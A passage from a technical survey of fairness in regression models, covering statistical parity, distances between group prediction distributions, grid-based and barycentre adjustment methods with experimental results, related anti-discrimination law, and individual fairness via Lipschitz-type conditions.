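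Some benchmark results are close to this noise. If a researcher splits *Communities and Crime* into two groups of about 1,000 each and tests on half the data, distances up to 0.086 are compatible with exact parity. An auditor can find the noise level for any of the measures by shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing the distance each time.

With a large sample, a test of exact parity will reject a model for differences too small to matter. *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) proposes a relaxed version of parity, on the grounds that absolute fairness is nearly always impossible when a model must also be useful. The user then has to decide how large a departure from parity to accept, just as they must choose ζ in bounded group loss.

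Measures based on distribution functions are also easier to estimate than those based on densities, which require smoothing the data first. Han, Jiang and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the estimated area between distribution functions shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the sample size. The error for the area between density curves shrinks more slowly, in proportion to N^(−4/5). In their simulations, the measure with the largest relative error was mutual information, which quantifies how much the prediction reveals about the group.

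### More than two groups, and their intersections

With several groups, each pair has its own distance, and researchers combine these distances in different ways. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) reports that the usual definition for regression takes the largest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance over all pairs. Wang and colleagues similarly cap the Wasserstein distance between every pair. Jiang and colleagues sum the pairwise W₁ distances, and Han, Jiang and colleagues average them.

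An average over pairs of groups can obscure a group that fares badly. Suppose nine groups have identical predictions and a tenth is at a distance of 1 from each of them. Only 9 of the 45 pairs include the tenth group, so the average distance is 0.2, while the maximum is 1.

The largest gap between groups depends only on the highest and lowest rates, so Sheng and colleagues suggest measures of inequality such as the Gini index. If four groups have selection rates of 20%, 50%, 50% and 80%, the largest gap is 60 points. The gap is also 60 points for rates of 20%, 20%, 80% and 80%, but the Gini index rises from 0.225 to 0.30. The index is relative, so rates of 1% and 2% count as just as unequal as rates of 40% and 80%. Whether this is desirable depends on the consequences of a small absolute difference.

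A model can satisfy parity for race and parity for sex separately without satisfying it for combinations of the two. Suppose a model predicts 8 for white men and Black women and 2 for white women and Black men, and the four groups are the same size. Half of each race and half of each sex gets an 8, so both checks pass. But among women, only the Black women get an 8. Dwork and colleagues noted more generally in 2011 that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subsets, and warned that someone could exploit this.

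In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) compared prediction errors rather than the predictions themselves. They found that in models of the recidivism scores in the COMPAS dataset, the overall difference in error by race was close to zero, but there was a clear difference among women. Differences between such subgroups are hard to detect when the subgroups are small. In their version of the Law School data, which has 20,802 students, the two smallest combinations of race and sex have 1,731 and 1,577. In a 20% test set, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between those two groups has to exceed about 0.11 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, compared with about 0.06 for white and non-white students overall.

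### Do different measures rank models alike?

A developer choosing between two models may care more about which is closer to parity than about the exact distance. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, tested whether that ranking depends on the measurement method. They trained 22 models, from random forests to neural networks, on each of three tasks: predicting grades in the Law School data, violent crime in *Communities and Crime*, and costs in an insurance dataset. Race was the protected attribute in the first two tasks and gender in the third. They scored every model with four methods and calculated how well the scores agreed.

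The first two methods were the 2019 comparison with the whole population and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between groups. The third, maximal correlation, is the strongest correlation between any function of the prediction and any function of the group. The fourth trains a classifier to infer a person's group from the prediction and uses its output to estimate the ratio of the groups' densities. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how two methods rank the models. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

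| Methods compared | Law School | Communities and Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population and Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Whole population and maximal correlation | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Whole population and density ratio | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov and maximal correlation | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov and density ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
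| Maximal correlation and density ratio | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The high figures in the first row offer limited reassurance because, with two groups, the largest whole-population difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance times a constant. The two methods must therefore rank models the same way, apart from rounding and estimation error. The other rows compare different quantities, and their agreement depends heavily on the dataset. On the insurance data, a model could easily be the fairer of two by one method and the less fair by another.

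With only 22 models, a correlation of 0.42 has an approximate 95% interval of 0 to 0.7. The study also had no true value to compare the methods with, so it cannot show which of them were inaccurate. Almajed and colleagues recommend reporting several measures. This helps most when the measures capture different things, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for selection rates and W₂ for the size of the gaps.

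### The case for statistical parity

One legal argument draws on the four-fifths rule in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which says a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe it as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, and cite research showing that vendors of hiring software treat it as a hard constraint.

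Exact parity guarantees that a score passes this rule at every cut-off. Approximate parity does not, because the rule uses the ratio of selection rates, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance measures the largest difference between them. A distance of 0.05 allows selection rates of 1% and 6%, which fail the rule badly, while rates of 50% and 60% pass even though they differ by twice as much. An employer that selects only a few top candidates therefore needs to check the ratio at the cut-offs it might use.

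A second argument for parity is that the recorded outcomes may be biased. Arrest records, for instance, reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the outcome untrustworthy, since the criterion does not use the outcome. A later section discusses how biased records affect bounded group loss, which does use it. Dwork and colleagues criticise parity but acknowledge that it also neutralises features that stand in for the protected attribute. Parity restricts the predictions themselves, so it does not matter whether race enters through a neighbourhood, a surname or a school.

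Whether parity is morally required depends on why the groups' predictions differ. Hertweck and colleagues use the example of an employer who wants to hire good salespeople but sees only CVs and interviews. If the groups are equally good at selling but CVs understate one group's ability, parity corrects a measurement error. If unequal schooling has left one group with less skill before it applies, the CVs may be accurate, and the argument for parity depends on the schooling being unjust.

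This suggests requiring parity if and only if the differences come from measurement error or social injustice. Hertweck and colleagues reject this rule because they find counterexamples. They conclude that knowing whether the differences are just is not enough to decide whether to require parity.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to statistical parity is that it ignores the outcome Y. In choosing a different criterion, *FairReweighing* points out that a model that predicts every outcome perfectly violates parity if outcomes are distributed differently in two groups. This model has zero loss in every group, and enforcing parity would make its predictions less accurate.

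Defenders can accept this and deny that it is a fault. *Fair Models in Credit* (2023), citing the philosopher Tim Räz, calls parity "non-conservative", meaning that it forces the status quo to change instead of reproducing it. That is a good reason to use parity when the status quo or its records are unjust, but a poor one when a model predicts something like a patient's dose of medicine, where the differences between groups may be real and ignoring them does harm. Conditional parity is an intermediate option that requires equal distributions only among people who match on some accepted factor, such as job experience. Someone then has to justify the choice of factor.

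The other standard objection is that parity allows careless selection within a group. *Machine learning fairness notions* describes an employer who selects men carefully and women at random. The selection rates are equal, but the women hired will tend to perform worse. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which the employer picks unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later.

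Continuous predictions can also satisfy statistical parity while being less accurate for one group. Suppose each of two groups has one person with an outcome of 2 and one with an outcome of 8. A model predicts both correctly in the first group and swaps them in the second. The predictions are 2 and 8 in both groups, so every measure of departure from parity is zero, but the second group has a mean squared error of 36.

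Training for the lowest average loss subject to parity offers some protection, since the swapped predictions could never have a lower average loss than the correct ones. It does not help if the available features are less informative about one group, or if the person building the model wants a bad result. Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examines the influential arguments against parity, including those of Dwork and colleagues, and finds the case against it "rather weak". The examples of careless selection show that parity is not enough to make a model fair, which is a narrower conclusion than critics often draw. They leave open whether parity should be one requirement among several. An auditor who adds a limit on each group's loss would catch the swapped predictions if the recorded outcomes can be trusted.

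## How a regression model is made to satisfy statistical parity

A model that predicts the same number for everyone satisfies statistical parity, so the difficulty is keeping the predictions accurate. One approach is to add parity constraints to training. Another is to train an ordinary model and then adjust its predictions.

### Training with a grid of cut-offs

Parity has to hold at every cut-off, which amounts to infinitely many constraints. Agarwal and colleagues make the number finite by scaling predictions to run from 0 to 1 and dividing this range into N equal cells. Each grid point z then defines a threshold classifier that outputs yes if the prediction is at least z and no otherwise. With N = 4, the grid points are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a prediction of 0.6 becomes yes, yes, no, no. Parity requires the share of yes outputs at each grid point to be the same in every group as in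 the whole population, up to the slack εₐ.

The next step is to express the loss in terms of these answers. Answering yes at z moves the prediction from the cell below z to the cell above it, so the cost of a yes is the resulting change in loss, multiplied by N:

c(y, z) = N × [ℓ(y, z + 1/(2N)) − ℓ(y, z − 1/(2N))]

With the paper's halved squared error, the cost of a yes at grid point z is z − y, where y is the outcome. For an outcome of 0.6, the costs at the grid points 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are −0.35, −0.10, 0.15 and 0.40. A yes lowers the loss only where its cost is negative, so the prediction with the lowest loss lies between 0.5 and 0.75, in the cell that contains the outcome. Apart from rounding and a constant, a prediction's loss equals the total cost of its yes answers, divided by N.

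Training has now become a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which each answer has its own price, with a constraint for every group and grid point. The algorithm resembles the one for bounded group loss:

1. Give each group and grid point two multipliers, one that penalises too many yes answers and one that penalises too few. Two groups and a grid of 40 need 160 multipliers.
2. Add the penalties to the costs. For a member of group a, a yes at z now costs c(y, z) + N × (λ(a, z)/pₐ − Σ λ(b, z)), where λ is the first multiplier minus the second, pₐ is the group's share of the data and the sum runs over all groups b.
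3. Find the model whose answers have the lowest total cost.
4. Update the multipliers and repeat, with the same stopping rule as before, then return a random mixture of the models.

If too many members of one group are above z, step 2 raises the cost of a yes at z for that group and lowers it for everyone else. If the penalties add 0.2 to every cost for a person with an outcome of 0.6, the costs become −0.15, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60, and the lowest-cost prediction falls to the cell between 0.25 and 0.5.

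Step 3 is slow because each training example turns into N examples, so 1,000 people and a grid of 40 produce 40,000. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a shortcut that finds the prediction with the lowest sum of loss and fairness penalty for each person, as in the example above, and fits an ordinary regression to these predictions instead of the true outcomes. This keeps the dataset at its original size, but it is a heuristic and may not find the model with the lowest total.

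The random mixture is harder to avoid here than under bounded group loss, because averaging the models' predictions can violate parity. Suppose one model predicts 2 and 8 for the two members of each group, and a second model differs only by swapping the two predictions in one group. Both models satisfy parity, but their average predicts 2 and 8 in one group and 5 and 5 in the other.

With high probability, the mixture's loss exceeds the best achievable loss, and its departures from parity exceed the chosen slacks, by amounts that shrink as the dataset grows, at rates like those for bounded group loss. The grid adds a separate error, which in the worst case raises the halved squared error by 1/N. For a grid of 40 that is 0.025, as large as the total loss of some models on the Law School data. The usual effect should be far smaller, since rounding to the middle of a cell moves a prediction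 by at most 0.0125. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* describes the grid as a key limitation of the method, because of both this error and the extra tuning.

### Results of the grid method

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with a grid of 40 on Law School, Communities and Crime, and Adult. Adult contains census records for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. They also drew random subsamples of 2,000 people from the two larger datasets. They used half of each dataset for training and half for testing.

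The method greatly reduced the departure from parity with little effect on the overall loss, except on Communities and Crime, where the trade-off was larger. In later tests by Chzhen and colleagues, the grid method cut a random forest's Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance on the Law School data from 0.11 to 0.04 and raised its mean squared error from 0.046 to 0.050, a 9% increase. On Communities and Crime, the distance fell from 0.45 to 0.13, but the error rose from 0.020 to 0.029, a 45% increase.

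In the original tests, the method matched or beat a linear model whose predictions had zero correlation with the protected attribute. On the full Adult dataset, a simpler method for classifiers, which enforces parity at only one cut-off, had a slightly lower loss for the same departure from parity across all cut-offs. On the small Adult sample, the difference was within statistical error. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the higher loss on the full dataset to the shortcut. They ran the full version of step 3 only on the three small datasets because the expanded data grow so quickly.

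### Adjusting predictions by rank

Chzhen and colleagues and, independently, Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, derived a formula for the most accurate group-aware model under exact parity. It starts from f*(x, a), the conditional mean prediction for a person in group a with features x. Let Fₐ and Qₐ be the distribution and quantile functions of these predictions in group a. The fair prediction is

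g(x, a) = Σ p_b × Q_b(Fₐ(f*(x, a))),

where the sum runs over all groups b and p_b is each group's share of the population. Fₐ gives the person's rank within their own group, and each Q_b gives the prediction at the same rank in group b. The fair prediction is the weighted average of these values.

Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the formula with salaries. Suppose 60% of candidates belong to group a and 40% to group b, and a model predicts their market salaries as follows:

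| Rank within group | Group a | Group b | Fair prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $30,000 | $25,000 | $28,000 |
| Median | $50,000 | $40,000 | $46,000 |
| 90th percentile | $90,000 | $60,000 | $78,000 |

Chzhen and colleagues point out that paying one median candidate from each group now costs $92,000 instead of $90,000. The total rises because it includes one person from each group, while the population has 60 people from group a for every 40 from group b. The average prediction across the whole population stays the same.

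### Why the weighted average is optimal

Noise adds the same amount to every model's mean squared error, so the most accurate fair model is the one whose predictions have the smallest average squared distance from f*.

Suppose first that the common distribution every group's predictions must have is already fixed, so that the only choice left is who gets which prediction. Keeping the people in each group in their original order minimizes the average squared change in their predictions. For group a, this minimum is by definition the squared Wasserstein distance W₂² between its original predictions and the common distribution. For example, if two people have predictions of 2 and 4 and the new values are 3 and 7, the squared changes add up to 1 + 9 = 10 if the order is kept and 25 + 1 = 26 if it is reversed.

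The common distribution assigns everyone at rank u the value q that minimises Σ pₐ(Qₐ(u) − q)², the weighted average squared difference from the groups' values at that rank. This q is the weighted mean Σ pₐQₐ(u). Using this mean at every rank gives the distribution with the smallest weighted average squared W₂ distance to the groups' distributions, which is called their Wasserstein barycentre.

The proof assumes that each group's original predictions have a continuous distribution. If everyone in a group had the same prediction, the model would have to randomise to spread the group's predictions over the common distribution.

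### The cost of exact parity

The same argument gives the price of parity. Le Gouic and colleagues state it as the increase in mean squared error over f*:

cost of parity = Σ pₐ × W₂²(group a's original predictions, the barycentre).

With two groups, this simplifies to pₐ(1 − pₐ) times the squared W₂ distance between the groups' original predictions. Suppose the predicted grades of two groups differ by half a grade point at every rank. If the groups are the same size, parity adds 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625 to the mean squared error. If they make up 84% and 16% of students, as in the Law School data, it adds only 0.034, because predictions for the larger group shift by only 0.08, while those for the smaller group shift by 0.42.

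The formula compares the fair model with f*, which nobody knows exactly, so in practice a developer adjusts the predictions of a fitted model. The result is the model satisfying parity that is closest to the fitted one. It is close to the most accurate fair model only if the fitted model was close to f*.

### The procedure in practice

The adjustment works with any regression model that has the protected attribute available at prediction time. Chzhen and colleagues carry it out as follows:

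1. Train the model on examples with known outcomes.
2. Collect further people from each group. Their outcomes are unnecessary, so this sample can be much larger.
3. Compute a prediction for each of them, add a tiny amount of random noise (about 0.00001) to break ties, and split each group's predictions into two halves.
4. For a new person, find the rank of their prediction in the first half of their own group's list.
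5. Look up the prediction at that rank in the second half of every group's list, and average these values with the group shares as weights.

Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between two groups is then at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people from the smaller group in step 2. This limit is 0.19 for 1,000 people and 0.06 for 10,000, and it holds however inaccurate the original model is. A separate result shows that the adjusted model is close to the best fair model if the original model is accurate and the samples are large, but this result requires stronger assumptions about the distribution of predictions.

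### Experiments with the barycentre method

Chzhen and colleagues compared their method with several others on five datasets. They trained on 70% of each dataset, tested on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 30 random splits. Besides Law School and Communities and Crime, they used grade averages from a US survey of young people (by race), the final grades of 649 Portuguese secondary-school students (by gender) and the first-semester grades of 5,000 students at an unnamed university (by gender). The table gives the mean squared error for random forests, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance in brackets.

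| Dataset | Ordinary forest | Grid method | Barycentre method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.020 (0.45) | 0.029 (0.13) | 0.033 (0.08) |
| Law School | 0.046 (0.11) | 0.050 (0.04) | 0.064 (0.02) |
| Youth survey | 0.055 (0.55) | 0.065 (0.07) | 0.070 (0.03) |
| Portuguese students | 3.59 (0.45) | 3.87 (0.07) | 4.18 (0.02) |
| University students | 1.31 (0.10) | 1.40 (0.02) | 1.49 (0.01) |

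The barycentre method raised the ordinary forest's error by 14% to 65%. Compared with the grid method, its error was about 12% higher on average and its distance about 53% lower. Chzhen and colleagues emphasise that the gain in fairness is larger than the loss in accuracy, but the two percentages measure different things, and cutting a distance from 0.04 to 0.02 may matter little. The results also do not show that either method is better, because the barycentre method aims for exact parity while the grid method allows some deviation from it, so they trade accuracy for fairness to different degrees.

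The Communities and Crime result agrees well with the formula for the increase in error. The two groups contain 970 and 1,024 communities, with average crime rates of 0.35 and 0.13. The W₂ distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their means, so if a model's average prediction in each group matches the average outcome, parity must add at least 0.25 × 0.22² = 0.012 to the mean squared error. The observed increase was 0.013.

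Some of the reported distances, however, look too small for ordinary test results. The Portuguese test sets contain about 195 students, so even a model with exact parity would show an average distance of about 0.12 by chance. The table lists 0.02 for the barycentre method and 0.07 for the grid method. The distances on the university data are also below the 0.04 expected, approximately, by chance among 1,500 students. Taking the ranks from the test students themselves would cancel the sampling noise in the barycentre method, but it would not explain the grid method's small distance. The distances on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence of how close to parity the models would be for new people. The Communities and Crime distance of 0.08 is plausible, since chance alone would produce about 0.07.

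### Parity within a tolerance

If exact parity increases the model's mean squared error too much, a user can choose a weaker requirement. Le Gouic and colleagues prove a general formula for this increase that covers any requirement that depends only on the groups' prediction distributions. The increase is the smallest weighted average squared W₂ distance from the original distributions to ones that meet the requirement.

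Wang and colleagues require the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups to be at most a tolerance ε. With two groups and squared error, the best adjustment leaves the weighted average at each rank alone and reduces the gap between the groups. How it does so depends on the choice of distance:

- Under W₁, it subtracts the same amount from every gap and closes the gaps that are smaller than this amount.
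- Under W₂, it multiplies every gap by the same factor.
- Under W∞, it cuts every gap larger than ε down to ε and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose two equally large groups differ by 1 at every rank in the lower half and by 7 at every rank in the upper half. A tolerance of 2.5 then leads to quite different models:

| Requirement | Gap in lower half | Gap in upper half | Added mean squared error |
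|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| W₁ at most 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.63 |
| W₂ at most 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.56 |
| W∞ at most 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.53 |
| Exact parity | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |

The version that adds the least error leaves most of the largest gap in place, so a tolerance means little unless the user also knows which distance it refers to. The W₂ row also shows that the first steps towards parity add the least error, since halving every gap adds only a quarter of the error that exact parity adds.

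### Parity at chosen points

Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, argue that real-world rules often concern only a few points of the distribution. For example, the EU's Pay Transparency Directive and the UK's gender pay gap regulations require employers to report medians and quartiles, and audits of lenders compare approval rates at the cut-offs in use. The paper's method requires a chosen share ℓ of every group to have predictions at or below a chosen threshold z, and it allows several pairs of ℓ and z.

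Their method rounds predictions to a grid and gives each person the value y that minimises

pₐ(y − f*(x, a))² + the sum of λ(a, z) over all thresholds z at or above y.

The multiplier λ(a, z) penalizes or rewards predictions at or below z. Moving a prediction across a threshold also adds a penalty equal to the squared distance moved, so with a single threshold, only predictions already close to it cross, and the others stay the same apart from rounding. This preserves accuracy, but the whole burden falls on people near the threshold. Charpentier and colleagues warn that the adjustment can change how these people are ranked and that badly chosen thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere.

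In tests on simulated data and the Communities and Crime dataset, constraints at a few points reduced the gaps at those points and typically reduced accuracy less than matching the full distributions did. Forcing one group to match the other group's quartiles can reduce accuracy more than using the quartiles of the whole population. The method's theoretical guarantee offers little support for these tests, because it suggests a grid size of about the cube root of the size of the adjustment sample. That is about 7 for the roughly 400 communities in the sample, but the experiments used 201.

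### Parity only in the upper tail

Le Nhat and colleagues enforce parity only above a threshold α. They fix the share p of each group that may fall at or below α. People whose rank within their group is p or lower keep their original prediction, capped at α. Everyone else gets the barycentre prediction or a value just above α, whichever is higher.

Suppose α is 3.0, p is one half, and the median prediction in one group is 3.4. The method then lowers every prediction in that group between 3.0 and 3.4 to exactly 3.0. In the other group, it may raise some predictions from well below 3.0 to just above it. To limit this distortion, a second version of the method chooses the value of p that minimises the error.

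Le Nhat and colleagues tested this second version with random forests on Law School, Communities and Crime, and a dataset of California house prices in which the groups were northern and southern California. As they lowered the threshold, the error rose, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance fell, and the results moved gradually from those of the ordinary model to those of the barycentre method.

### Parity only in means

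Another relaxation, which Le Gouic and colleagues give as an example of their general formula, limits how much the groups' average predictions vary. With two groups, adding a constant to each group's predictions is enough to make the averages equal, and it raises the mean squared error by pₐ(1 − pₐ) times the squared difference between the original averages.

The accuracy gained by requiring only equal means, instead of full parity, depends on the data. If two groups have the same average but different spreads, equalising the means adds no error, while full parity may add a lot. On Communities and Crime, by the estimate above, equalising the means accounts for about 0.012 of the 0.013 increase in error. Requiring only equal means there would improve accuracy very little over full parity, and would give up the guarantee of equal selection rates at every cut-off.

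### Losses other than squared error

*Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* extends the rank-based approach to other losses. Its method first fits a model and computes each person's rank within their group, as before. To turn ranks into predictions, it then pools the groups and fits a single non-decreasing function by minimizing the loss. Any such function satisfies parity because ranks have the same distribution in every group, so the second step needs no fairness constraint.

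For squared error, the best function is the weighted average of the groups' quantiles, so the method reproduces the barycentre formula. Other losses can treat the groups quite differently. Suppose the predictions at some rank are 2 for a group with 70% of the population and 10 for the other 30%. Squared error gives a common prediction of 4.4. Absolute error gives a median instead of a mean. If outcomes vary little around the predictions, this median is close to 2, so nearly all the change is to the smaller group's predictions.

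The tests covered quantile regression on the Communities and Crime dataset and a count model of how many daily activities older Americans need help with. The protected attribute in the count model was marital status. On the crime data, the method achieved a lower loss than an earlier approach by Liu and colleagues, which searches for the fair predictions closest to those of an ordinary quantile model, and it kept the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance low. In simulations of a third loss, imposing parity increased the loss more when the original difference between the groups was larger, as it does for squared error.

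### Using the protected attribute at prediction time

All of the rank-based methods require a person's group to compute their rank. Many organisations do not have this information, and some people decline to give it or belong to more than one category. A person's group also affects their prediction. In the salary example, an original prediction of $50,000 becomes $46,000 for someone in group a. In group b, $50,000 is above the group's median, so the fair prediction is higher than $46,000. A later section covers what this means for individual fairness.

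Such differences can also be illegal. In the 1980s the US Employment Service reported job-seekers' scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group, a practice known as race norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it by forbidding employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The barycentre method also converts ranks within groups to a common scale, so the same ban would apply to an American employer who used it on such a test. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B prohibit creditors from basing decisions on race or sex, and Regulation B generally prevents them from asking about race outside mortgage lending. In the EU, a 2011 Court of Justice ruling ended the use of sex in setting individual insurance premiums.

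These laws differ by country and by use, but a developer can still run a group-aware model as a benchmark where the data are lawfully available. A group-blind model is a special case of a group-aware model, one that ignores A, so no group-blind model that satisfies exact parity can have a lower mean squared error than the barycentre.

The grid method becomes group-blind if the developer leaves A out of the features and uses it only to calculate the penalties during training. The model can then change predictions only through features that carry information about the group. Suppose 80% of group b and 20% of group a live in the north of a city, the rest live in the south, and no other feature is related to the group. Exact parity then requires predictions to have the same distribution in the north as in the south. If northern residents originally had lower predictions, the model raises predictions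 for everyone in the north, including members of group a. Members of group b in the south get lower predictions, although the constraint was meant to help their group.

The law is less settled on this use of A during training than on the use of A in the prediction itself. Training still requires data that record A, and Charpentier and colleagues note that collecting and storing such data raises privacy concerns.

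## Individual fairness as a limit on how predictions may differ

Bounded group loss and statistical parity both concern whole groups, so a model can satisfy both and still give very different predictions to two people who are almost identical. Individual fairness limits that difference using a distance d(x, x′), which measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. The smaller the distance, the closer their predictions must be.

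### The Lipschitz condition

For the randomised classifiers of Dwork and colleagues, the condition is

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every pair of people x and x′,

where M(x) is the set of outcome probabilities for person x and D measures how much two such sets differ. For a yes/no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Applicants at a distance of 0.05 can then have chances of admission that differ by at most five percentage points.

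A regression model outputs a number, so the absolute difference between two predictions takes the place of D. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, give the usual form, which with K as the constant is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. The Lipschitz constant K converts units of distance into units of prediction. If d is the difference between two students' scores on the law school admission test (LSAT) and K is 0.02, students five points apart can have predicted grades that differ by at most 0.1. Measuring d in other units changes K, so K can be interpreted only if the researcher also reports d.

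The condition restricts only the differences between predictions. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives the example of a system that advises a college to reject every applicant, which treats similar people similarly because it treats everyone the same. A system that adds the same large amount to everyone's recidivism risk score also satisfies the condition if the original scores did. The condition also allows the order of the predictions to be reversed. If f satisfies it, so does −f, which ranks the best applicants last.

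Unlike statistical parity, individual fairness can hold for scores and fail once someone applies a cut-off. Predicted grades of 2.99 and 3.01 are almost equal, but a cut-off of 3.0 admits one student and rejects the other. Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by randomising decisions, so that their condition covers each person's chance of the final decision. Some sharp distinctions are deliberate. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that strictly treating like cases alike would forbid age limits such as a minimum driving age.

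### The weaker (ε, δ) version

John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, use a version with two tolerances:

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

Here ε sets how close two people must be to count as similar, and δ sets how much their predictions can differ. In practice, John and colleagues give each feature its own threshold, and two people are similar if they differ by no more than the threshold on each feature. Two students might count as similar if their LSAT scores are within 2 points and their undergraduate grade averages are within 0.1. A threshold of zero requires an exact match. An unlimited threshold, which a developer might choose for race, means two people can differ by any amount on that feature and still count as similar.

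Every model that meets the Lipschitz condition also meets the (ε, δ) condition with δ = Kε. The reverse is not true, although *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) presents the two forms as equivalent. With K = 0.05 per LSAT point, the Lipschitz condition allows predictions to differ by 0.1 for students two points apart, by 0.05 for students one point apart, and not at all for students with the same score. The (ε, δ) condition with ε = 2 and δ = 0.1 allows a difference of 0.1 in all three cases.

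Xu and Strohmer (2024) point out in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that only the (ε, δ) version lets a group-aware model give different predictions to two people with equal features but different groups. If d ignores the protected attribute, such a pair is at distance zero, so a bound of K times the distance requires equal predictions however large K is. The (ε, δ) version lets their predictions differ by up to δ. A later section shows how this affects the conflict with statistical parity.

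*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) relaxes the Lipschitz condition by adding a small constant to its right-hand side. Predictions for two people at distance zero can then differ by up to that constant, and the limit still rises with distance.

### Measuring compliance

An auditor who has predictions and a measure of distance between people can summarise compliance in several ways. The amounts of computation below are for 20,000 people, roughly the size of the Law School dataset.

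| Measure | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ratio | the largest value of \|f(x) − f(x′)\| / d(x, x′) | about 200 million pairs |
| Share of violating pairs | the share of pairs whose gap exceeds the limit | a random sample of pairs is often enough |
| Inconsistency among k nearest neighbours | the average of \|f(x) − mean prediction of x's k neighbours\| | one search for neighbours, then 100,000 look-ups per model if k = 5 |

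The worst ratio is the smallest K for which the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the data. It depends on a single pair, often one with a tiny distance in the denominator, so it can change greatly from sample to sample. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) therefore reports the 0.99 quantile of the ratios. This quantile is more stable but leaves out the worst 1% of pairs, which is two million pairs here. The pairs that involve any of 100 particular people make up slightly less than 1% of the total, so a model could give those 100 people arbitrary predictions without affecting the measure much.

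The share of violating pairs takes the least effort to estimate. With 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is at most one percentage point. However, the (ε, δ) version counts only close pairs. If one pair in a thousand is close, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten of them, which is too few, so the auditor has to search for close pairs instead. A sample also cannot establish that every pair complies, because it may miss the violating pairs.

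Consistency compares each prediction with the average of the neighbours' predictions, so opposite differences can cancel. If a person's prediction is 3.0 and their two neighbours' predictions are 2.0 and 4.0, the inconsistency is zero, although each neighbour's prediction differs from the person's by one point. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, citing work by Waller and colleagues, but use the measure because it is simple.

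All three measures cover only people in the data. John and colleagues look for violations among all possible inputs by searching for the two similar inputs whose predictions differ most. For a linear regression with continuous features, the largest difference is found by multiplying the size of each feature's coefficient by its threshold and adding the results. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to a predicted grade for each LSAT point and 0.5 for each point of undergraduate average. With thresholds of 2 and 0.1, the largest difference is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, so the model passes at δ = 0.1. If the model also adds 0.2 for one racial group and the threshold for race is unlimited, the largest difference is 0.29 and the model fails. John and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard for polynomials of degree two or more, so no known method solves every case quickly.

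*Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) offers a test that falls between these approaches. For each person in the data, it generates a similar input that the model treats differently. The auditor then divides the model's loss on the generated inputs by its loss on the originals. A ratio well above 1 is evidence of unfairness. Unlike the Lipschitz condition, the test requires true outcomes, because it uses losses.

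### Scores for each person

A list of violating pairs does not directly identify the people whom the model treats inconsistently. Zhao and Ng score each person by the absolute difference between that person's prediction and a weighted average of the predictions for everyone within a chosen radius, with more weight on closer neighbours.

If every pair within the radius satisfies the Lipschitz condition, nobody's score can exceed K times the radius, because the score is the absolute value of an average of differences that are each within that limit. A score within the limit does not guarantee that every pair satisfies the condition, since positive and negative differences can cancel, as they can with nearest neighbours. Zhao and Ng therefore describe their measure as a relaxation of pairwise fairness. They also report the average absolute difference between neighbours, which avoids this cancellation.

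If the radius is too small, many people have no neighbours, and their score is zero by construction. An auditor who overlooked this would count the most unusual people as the most fairly treated. Zhao and Ng advise reporting how many people have at least one neighbour. If the radius is too large, the average includes people who are too different to compare. A person's score can also change when the comparison population changes, even if their prediction stays the same.

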